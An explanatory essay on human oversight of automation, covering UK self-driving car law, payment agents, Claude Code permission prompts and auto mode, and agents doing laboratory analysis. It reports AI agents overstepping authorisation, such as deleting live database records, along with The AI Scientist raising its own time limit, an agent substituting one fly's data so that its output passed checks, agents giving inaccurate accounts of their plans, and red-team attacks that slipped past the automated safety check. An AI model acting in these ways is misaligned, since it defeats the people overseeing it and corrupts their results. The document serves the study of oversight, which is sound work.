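*Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the second part of the Act, sets out when the user-in-charge can face prosecution. Section 47 gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car is driven. If the car jumps a red light while she is reading a newspaper, she commits no offence. The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so the law can still require her to be sober and hold a licence.

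It can also protect her after she takes over. Suppose the car swerves towards a cyclist and she grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. She is now driving, but she is not guilty of an offence that results from the swerve unless her driving after she took the wheel fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Under this rule, turning the wheel at the last moment, as Vasquez did, would not make the user responsible for what the car had already done.

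Under section 48, the user's immunity ends when the car has issued a proper transition demand and the period for taking over has run out. Before that, she has no duty to watch the road. Afterwards, the law treats her as the driver even if she has not touched the controls. But under section 48(2), she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed takeover.

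A user might sleep through a demand to take over on a motorway. If the car then drifts into the next lane and hits someone, it has failed to do what section 7 requires. The user keeps her immunity, and the company is responsible for any danger that a safe fallback should have prevented. If the car instead slows down with its hazard lights on and stops safely, but in a place where stopping is an offence, the exception does not apply and she may have to answer for the obstruction.

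A user can also lose her immunity by, for example, parking illegally and walking away, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. She commits a separate offence if she switches on the self-driving feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. She has time to think before making any of these choices.

Under section 51, a person who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. She will usually need the car's records for this, and the manufacturer may control them. In the Benavides case, Tesla denied having certain data about the crash until an outside expert retrieved it, and the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. If a user relies on section 48(2), however, she needs only enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car failed to handle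 the missed takeover safely, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

These protections apply only once the government has authorised a car, which the Secretary of State cannot do until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In December 2025, the government issued a call for evidence on the detailed rules, and it aims to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

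### How long a takeover takes

The Act does not define "long enough" in seconds. Vasquez's three-second response to the earlier alert was about average. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes, as people are tempted to do in a self-driving car.

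The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time to allow, because slower drivers need longer. Many experiments also simulate emergencies, in which people respond faster. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and they took from about two seconds to almost 26. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers who had taken back control could need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

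UN Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision, normally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand before it begins to bring itself to a stop. It can begin sooner after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the experiments, but it would have been too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers. This matters less if the car can stop safely by itself. The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, without waiting for the driver. Uber left these urgent decisions to the driver, who had very little time to make them.

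### A transition demand for payments

The finance manager who oversees an invoice agent has a problem that the Act would recognise. At ten to five on a Thursday, the agent asks her to approve a supplier's new bank account. Her company could apply the five requirements of section 7 to that message:

| Requirement for a car | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| The user can perceive the demand | The message reaches the manager through a channel she checks, or goes to a named deputy if she is away |
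| She has time to prepare and take over | She has until five on Friday, so she can telephone the supplier on the number in the original contract |
| The car drives safely in the meantime | The agent pays other invoices but sends nothing to this supplier |
| The car alerts her again at the end | The agent sends a second message to her and her deputy at five on Friday |
| The car copes safely if she does not respond | The payment stays on hold |

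The notice would also have to include the address the agent wrote to for confirmation, because the manager, unlike a driver, cannot see the situation directly.

Holding a payment is usually a safe default, because a late payment costs less than a payment to a fraudster. If *m* and *C* are again the probability and cost of a wrong payment, and *d* is the cost of delay, holding is cheaper when *m* × *C* > *d*. With a possible loss of £5,000 and a late charge of £40, the company should hold the payment if the chance of fraud is above 0.8%. But if the payment is an insurance premium and missing the deadline would cost £2,000, holding makes sense only if the chance of an error is above 40%. The company has to choose the default for each kind of payment beforehand, and whoever chooses it should be able to defend the choice.

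The Act also suggests a fair division of responsibility. The manager would not be responsible for payments the agent made without calling her. If she ignored a proper demand, she would be responsible for the late charge. If the agent reached the deadline and paid the fraudster anyway, the people who built or configured it would be responsible for the loss, as a carmaker would be if its car's fallback failed. The manager would still be responsible for what she could control at the start, such as switching the agent on when she knew its list of suppliers was out of date, just as a driver is responsible for setting off in an obviously dangerous car.

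The principle is in one respect easier to apply in an office, because most payments can wait a day while someone decides what to do, and a car on a motorway cannot. When a company gives its manager ten minutes to approve a new bank account, it has usually chosen that deadline itself.

Handovers in the office are harder in other ways too. A transition demand always requires the user to take over driving, and her licence shows that she has learned to drive. The payment agent's questions vary, and more notice would help the manager with the one about Irish law only if it gave her time to find a lawyer. A single minimum notice period, like the ten seconds in Regulation 157, would therefore make little sense. The agent would have to choose both the deadline and the recipient to suit each question.

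A driver also deals with one car at a time. If a company runs several agents, twelve demands may reach the manager at four o'clock, all with a deadline of five. If each takes 15 minutes, she would need three hours to handle them all, so the company would have to set deadlines according to the length of her queue.

A safe stop can also be hard to define for an agent that has already done part of the work. By the time it asks about the bank account, it may have emailed the supplier to promise payment on Friday or cancelled an order with someone else, and holding the money does not undo those steps. The agent would have to ask before its first irreversible step, which requires recognising that step in advance.

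The most serious difference is that nobody has to authorise a payment agent. A transition demand helps only when the software detects that it needs a person, and Uber's detected this too late. For cases where a demand doesn't help, the British Act bars authorisation of cars that need constant watching and makes an organisation responsible for those that are authorised. A finance manager has no such protection unless her employer provides it. The employer could test the agent on past invoices, name an executive to answer for the payments it makes on its own, and promise in writing not to discipline the manager for them. If the employer only adds a polite message and a deadline, she may still be blamed for an invoice she never saw.

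## Approving a coding agent's actions: the Claude Code studies

Many programmers already work with agents that ask for approval at unpredictable moments. One is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks it in ordinary language to fix a bug or add a feature, and it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. In manual mode, the default for most users until August 2026, it stops to ask permission before most actions that could change something. Anthropic has published figures on how users respond to these requests, and an experiment in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

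### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, shows a typical permission prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can choose yes, no, or "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind, and can usually add a comment, such as a reason for refusing.

In manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the project folder without asking. It asks before it edits files, searches the web or runs commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. A user therefore knows which kinds of action lead to a prompt, but not which commands she will have to approve, because the agent chooses them as it works. If its first repair fails a test, it looks for another cause and may need a command that she had no reason to expect when she made the request. Her answers also affect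 later prompts, because when she chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves the rule for all future sessions in that project.

The number of prompts is hard to predict too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore concern decisions that users mostly leave to the agent.

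*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% had doubts about whether the agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different.

Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Almost two-thirds said they checked unexpected requests more closely. That fits the flight simulator experiments, in which people monitored a machine better when its reliability varied. But a user has to read a request to notice that it is unexpected.

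### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

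The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check stopped alone.

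The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not change. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention from approving many requests in a row. But Anthropic does not say whether it timed the swap at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Part of the reason may be that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and each tester saw only one dangerous command.

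The rate among developers at work could be well above or below 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A developer who might destroy her own company's records has more reason to read the command, and knows more about what it would affect. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, and a real mistake may be harder to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands they were shown.

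People have done much better in other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions, the exact action and a summary of how earlier steps related to it stopped 76%, but they took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and refused slightly more of the safe requests.

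In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. The group that had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Some of them were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so people may have approved them because they welcomed the help.

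Bad requests were common in both experiments, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. A developer sees many prompts, few of them dangerous, so her results are likely to be closer to those of Anthropic's testers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with each request, and finds that passing more actions to that reviewer can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it agrees with the decline that Anthropic measured.

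### What an approval is worth

These figures make it possible to estimate how much safer a command is once a user has approved it. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and approves 97% of the safe ones. The 97% is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users approve, according to Anthropic, and it should be close to the figure for safe prompts if nearly all prompts are safe. Out of a million prompts:

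- 1,000 are dangerous, and she approves 864 of them;
- 999,000 are safe, and she approves 969,030 of them.

Of the 969,894 commands she approves, 864 are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,120. Before her review, the chance that a command was dangerous was 1 in 1,000, so her review reduced it by only about 11%.

The general formula is:

*odds of danger after approval = odds before × (share of dangerous commands approved ÷ share of safe commands approved)*

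Here the last term is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or 0.89. It would be 1 for someone who approved 97% of prompts at random, because that person would also approve 97% of the dangerous ones. The result does not depend much on the guess of 1 in 1,000. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and the user caught the same share, her approval would still reduce the chance by about 11%.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands approved | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
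|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| User after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 97% | about 1 in 1,020 |
| User, average | 13.6% | 97% | about 1 in 1,120 |
| User early in a session | 17% | 97% | about 1 in 1,170 |
| Automated check | 89% | 99.6% | about 1 in 9,000 |

The last row is approximate because the 99.6% comes from an earlier test on the work of Anthropic staff. But the difference between the user and the automated check is too large for that to matter much.

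A log with "approved by user" beside every command is therefore very weak evidence that the commands were safe. It is also weak evidence that a user was careless. About six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so a user who does the same has done no worse than most people would. An investigator who wants to blame her needs more than the click, such as evidence that she recognised the command or had received a warning about it.

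It would still be fair to ask her for an explanation. The command was on her screen, and she had the authority to refuse it. Unlike the operator of Uber's test car, she had no deadline, because the agent waits for an answer. She should be able to say what she thought the command would do. But if it was her sixtieth prompt that day, whoever decided to rely on sixty prompts has more to explain than she does. An employer can calculate beforehand that, on the figures above, a user who answers 100 prompts a day would meet a dangerous one every ten working days and catch about one in seven of them.

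Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

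There is a stronger case for holding a user accountable for turning off the prompts than for approving one of them, because she can take as long as she likes to decide and can consider what the agent could damage. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also reports that users turn the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. If her employer expects her to work too fast to read them, the employer is partly responsible.

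### Plans and single commands

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it studies the project and writes down what it intends to change before it edits anything. The user can then approve the plan or tell the agent to keep planning. In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A plan comes when the user expects it, after she has described the task and before the agent starts editing. She also knows she will have to decide whether the agent has understood what she wants. She can judge that better than she can judge a particular command, because users make most of the decisions about what to do. And she has one document to read instead of dozens of prompts. The difference in rejection rates is what one would expect if people gave more thought to a few predictable requests.

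There are other explanations, however. A plan is larger than a command and may contain twenty choices, any of which could lead the user to send it back. Many of her objections will be matters of taste, such as a preference for a simpler design. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to improve it, and wastes little work because the agent has not started. Most single commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate does not prove inattention. If 1 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of them.

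Plans also give the user more information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans are among the most informative things users have to approve, while most prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Users might think as carefully about commands as they do about plans if the prompts explained commands equally well.

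Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to make people review them carefully. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 67% of the requests they saw for actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" did not see those requests, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, Yan found no sign that people who received fewer prompts examined them more carefully.

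The 39% figure measures how often users want something changed, which may have little to do with danger. A better test would be to put a dangerous step in a plan and count how many users notice it, as Anthropic did with single commands.

Approving a plan also changes what the user is answerable for. If she approves a plan to remove unused files, she can reasonably be asked why she wanted them removed, but she has not approved every deletion the agent later decides is part of the plan.

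### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

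Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. A beginner approves each action and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches what it does and steps in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which suggests that some users were following the work closely. Anthropic concludes that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

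The same figures could mean that users are withdrawing from oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that in more than 90% of cases, even experienced users do not intervene. A turn can include dozens of actions, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns lets nearly all actions pass. The increase in interruptions may not show closer attention, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

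Both interpretations could be right about different users. The study cannot show which is more common because it did not count the harmful actions that users failed to stop. In late 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often may be justified in such cases. But in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and people may underreport such habits.

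It is harder to hold a user accountable for monitoring an agent than for approving its commands. Approving a command leaves a record of her decision, but failing to interrupt one leaves none, so an investigator cannot tell whether she misjudged the risk or wasn't watching. The investigator can more usefully ask about choices the user made beforehand, such as whether she let the agent work on the only copy of something important.

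The agent also decides when to involve her. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. It is encouraging that the agent asks more often on complex tasks, because they probably contain more decisions that a person should make. But Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. A user who relies on it to ask is in the same position as the finance manager, whose invoice agent contacts her only "when it needs help".

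### Replacing routine approval with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, and it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how it works. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A second model checks most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It first makes a quick judgement that errs on the side of blocking, then reconsiders any action it would have blocked. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find another way to do the task.

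In the March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The case for switching to it therefore depends on how many people review carefully, and the August experiment suggests that few do.

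Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, so the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions it flagged. For example, if 63 out of 100,000 sessions did serious harm in each mode, the modes would be equally safe. But if the system flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%.

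Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may involve riskier work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much better evidence because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers let its agents work for longer, though it paid outsiders for some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples. The share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check.

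An independent study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, is less favourable. It tested the automated checks in three products. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and the other two products did worse. Most of these actions broke limits that the user's request had not mentioned. When the researchers added the limits to the request, Claude Code's check approved only 8% of the same actions and wrongly blocked far fewer permitted actions.

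These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. An automated check can recognise a clearly dangerous command, but it cannot enforce a limit nobody has told it about. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague could, if she read the approval prompt, catch an error that the check would miss. In auto mode she has to provide that knowledge at the start, so it is more reasonable to ask how she worded her request than whether she noticed a particular command.

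In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a crude deferral rule because it counts blocks without estimating whether she would judge the command better than the check. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information she may be able to supply about her systems. If the agent is running unattended, the action does not go ahead.

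These calls are much rarer than ordinary prompts, and a larger share of them should matter. With the earlier figures, the check would block 890 dangerous commands and about 4,000 safe ones out of every million commands. About 18% of the blocked commands would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all prompts, so dangerous commands would no longer be rare among those the user reviews.

The decisions are also harder. She may not have looked at the work for an hour. The agent chose the command after its other attempts failed, and she has to decide whether the agent or the check is right about it. Approving the command turns auto mode back on, so she may be tempted to approve it if she wants to return to her own work. In Yan's experiment, an AI model picked out all seven actions that went beyond the task and passed them to one group of users to approve or reject. The users approved 46% of them,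 though the prompts did not tell them that the model had found anything wrong.

A user in this position could justify her decision if Claude Code showed her what the agent was trying to do and why the check flagged the command. She cannot answer in the same way for commands that the check wrongly allows, because she never sees them. The check wrongly allowed 116 commands in the August experiment.

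She can also overrule some blocks by telling the agent that an action is allowed. According to Anthropic, her message must name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and it normally permits the action only once. This takes more effort than clicking "yes", and it leaves a record that she knew about the danger. If the action then destroys something, it is fair to hold her responsible for approving it.

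## Checking an agent's finished work: a computational biology laboratory

A Claude Code user in auto mode may see only the result of a task and a record of the agent's steps. The record does not mark the agent's questionable choices, so she has to find them before she can judge them. Scientists at a computational biology laboratory have this problem whenever they test agents on ordinary laboratory work. They write a task, run agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it without watching continuously, and then examine the results, logs and failures. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes what they learned from observing this team.

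### Delegating an action and delegating a judgement

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asked an agent to do and what the agent did. The agent may misunderstand the goal, understand the goal but choose a poor plan, or depart from a good plan when a tool returns an error.

People have long delegated actions to machines, but with an agent they also delegate judgement about how to do the task. The old invoice software paid an invoice after the finance manager had judged it valid, so her company had delegated only the payment. An agent also makes that judgement when it reads the contract and decides that a fuel surcharge is allowed. An auditor could check the old software by confirming that the right sum went to the right account, but with an agent she must also check whether it had a good reason to pay.

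An agent may also make decisions that nobody meant to leave to it. The company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to run experiments and write them up, and limited how long each experiment could take. When some experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished results would not have known that the limit had changed.

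### One fly for the whole group

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of video. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the scientists had decided to accept. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies. Instead, it had copied the data from one fly, which had an unusually large amount of labelled data, to stand for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group average. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

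An agent's method matters even when it gets the right average. Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5. An agent that copies the third fly's data five times also gets 5, but in its data every fly reacts identically. A scientist who relied on that data would think the light had a very consistent effect, when one fly had reacted nine times as strongly as another.

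The scientists could test the output only because they already knew roughly what the answer should be. In ordinary research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so a wrong number from an unrepresentative fly could look as plausible as a right one.

More tests would make a lucky pass less likely. If one fly in five is close enough to its group's average, the shortcut would pass one test 20% of the time, but three tests with different groups of flies less than 1% of the time. The team could also require the agent to report an average for every fly, which would make identical figures easy to spot. But someone has to think of this shortcut before adding that requirement, and the agent may find a different shortcut next time.

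### A plot that shows whether the fly is walking

Ryo used a more general check for a different task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (moving through the air). He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines do not alternate, something went wrong before the agent began labeling.

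He could choose this check without knowing how the agent would do the analysis, because any method had to produce data that resembled a walking fly. He could therefore decide in advance what to look at and what would count as a failure, which restored much of the foreseeability that an agent takes away. Similarly, a finance manager reviewing a month of payments could ask the bank, rather than the agent, for a list of accounts that had received money for the first time, and compare it with the suppliers' contracts.

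The rest of the leg analysis has several steps, and an agent can make a mistake at each one:

1. Computer vision software records the position of each leg tip in every frame.
2. The agent converts the positions into speeds.
3. It smooths the speeds, because otherwise small measurement errors would make the labels flicker between stance and swing.
4. It applies a cut-off. In Ryo's example, a speed below 20 means that the leg is on the ground, and a speed above 20 means that it is moving.
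5. It uses a second file to keep only the periods when the fly is walking, because a leg that moves during grooming is not taking a step.

Ryo liked the cut-off because he could see it as a line on the graph. He accepted that an agent might use another valid method, such as a trained classifier, but he would still need to know that the agent had applied it to the right data and frames.

An agent can easily match labels to the wrong frames. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph looks reasonable.

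Suppose a leg spends ten frames on the ground and then five in the air. A shift of one frame mislabels one frame when the leg lifts and another when it lands, so 2 labels in every 15 are wrong. The leg still appears to spend a third of its time in the air, so a scientist who checked only that proportion would miss the error. The error would matter to a scientist who wanted to know exactly when the leg moved, for example to compare the timing with activity in the fly's brain.

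Ryo's plot would not reveal this error either, because the lines still alternate if the data for both legs shift together. A scientist who thinks of the problem can test for it with a short recording in which she already knows the frame where the leg lifts. A check chosen in advance makes a reviewer's job more predictable, but it only catches errors that would change the feature she chose to look at.

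### Ninety messages for one trivia question

If no simple check is available, the reviewer may have to read the record of what the agent did. Passi and Singh illustrate the effort this takes with Magentic-One, a team of five agents that plan, write and run code, read files and browse the web. In one test, the agents had to identify the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

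The original study, *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the agents got the answer wrong. The researchers chose this question and a similar one about baseball because the agents consistently got both wrong. They gave six people with computer science backgrounds the correct answers and asked them to find out what had gone wrong. In sessions where these participants could also edit the agents' messages, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried a change. Eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of them succeeded.

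These reviewers had an advantage over most reviewers because they knew from the start that there was an error to find. One of the errors on the baseball question was that the agents tended to give a famous player's statistics instead of those of the player who fitted the question. The wrong answer was a real statistic for a real player, so nothing in it would have made an ordinary reader suspicious.

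Shorter records alone do not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in agents' records and felt overwhelmed when the records were long. Summaries were shorter but could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried out a step. An improved display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many participants checked the agent's work by doing the task themselves in a web browser, which is reliable for a trivia question but removes the reason for using an agent.

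Software may be better than people at reading these records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that a language model checking AI-produced research for four kinds of flaw did little better than chance when it had only the finished paper, but much better when it also had the logs and code. A laboratory could use such a model to flag steps for a scientist to examine, although she would then depend on a second AI system to find the faults of the first.

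### Four conditions and three practices

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** she understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what counts as acceptable work.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- **Control:** she can direct its work, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding a method.
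- **Intervention:** she can stop it, redirect it or undo its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. The operator of Uber's test car could brake at any moment, but she had no signal that the software had misjudged where Elaine Herzberg was going. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they studied concentrate on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of what an agent has done.

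A person can try to meet these conditions before, during or after the agent's work. Before it starts, she can set permissions and budgets, give instructions and revise the agent's plan. Preventing a mistake takes the least effort at this stage, but she has to foresee it. Members of the laboratory argued about how much to include in the agent's instructions. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and let it choose the method. A long prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only be assembling an answer the scientists had already worked out.

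For a scientist who wants a correct result, putting the solution in the prompt would be a good thing. But writing everything down takes time, which can cancel the benefit of delegating. In one small experiment, the long prompt also cost more to run, and the agent did only slightly worse with the short one. Still, if the scientists had written "calculate an average for each fly first", they could have checked the agent's work against a clear instruction.

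She can monitor the agent while it works and stop it if something looks wrong. Passi and Singh consider this even harder than reading the record afterwards, because the plan and the relevant information keep changing as she tries to follow them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they rarely monitored agents during the work. Most relied on dividing the work into small tasks beforehand and reviewing the code at the end.

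Auditing the finished work gives her more time, but she may find the error only after someone has relied on the result. The developers also found it hard to review code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent corrected a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To save time, some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

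The proxy fly shows the risk of both shortcuts. The agent's result passed the laboratory's test, and an agent can describe a sound plan without following it. An agent's later account of its reasoning can also be incomplete or false, so an auditor needs a record that the software makes automatically as each step happens.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. But they suggest that even people with the right expertise look for ways to avoid a full review. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer found that the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them. That is a reason to put more effort into steering.

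### Whether overseeing agents wears down skill

All these practices need a person who knows the work. Ryo recognised the proxy fly as a mistake because he knew how biologists analyse such data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose this kind of expertise when they supervise agents instead of doing the work. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer" and present it as a new case of Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

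Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could make itself worse, though they have not measured this. Companies often train AI models on people's approval, and a tired reviewer may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If a company treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will encourage more such plans, and reviewers will examine them even less.

The strongest study they cite on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors in Poland had begun using software that points out possible growths in the bowel during the examination. Researchers compared examinations the same doctors did without the software before and after it was introduced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.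 The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations.

A fall of six percentage points could mean that some patients developed cancers that a doctor might have prevented. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the result as a reason for further research rather than an established effect.

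A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors over 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

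| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

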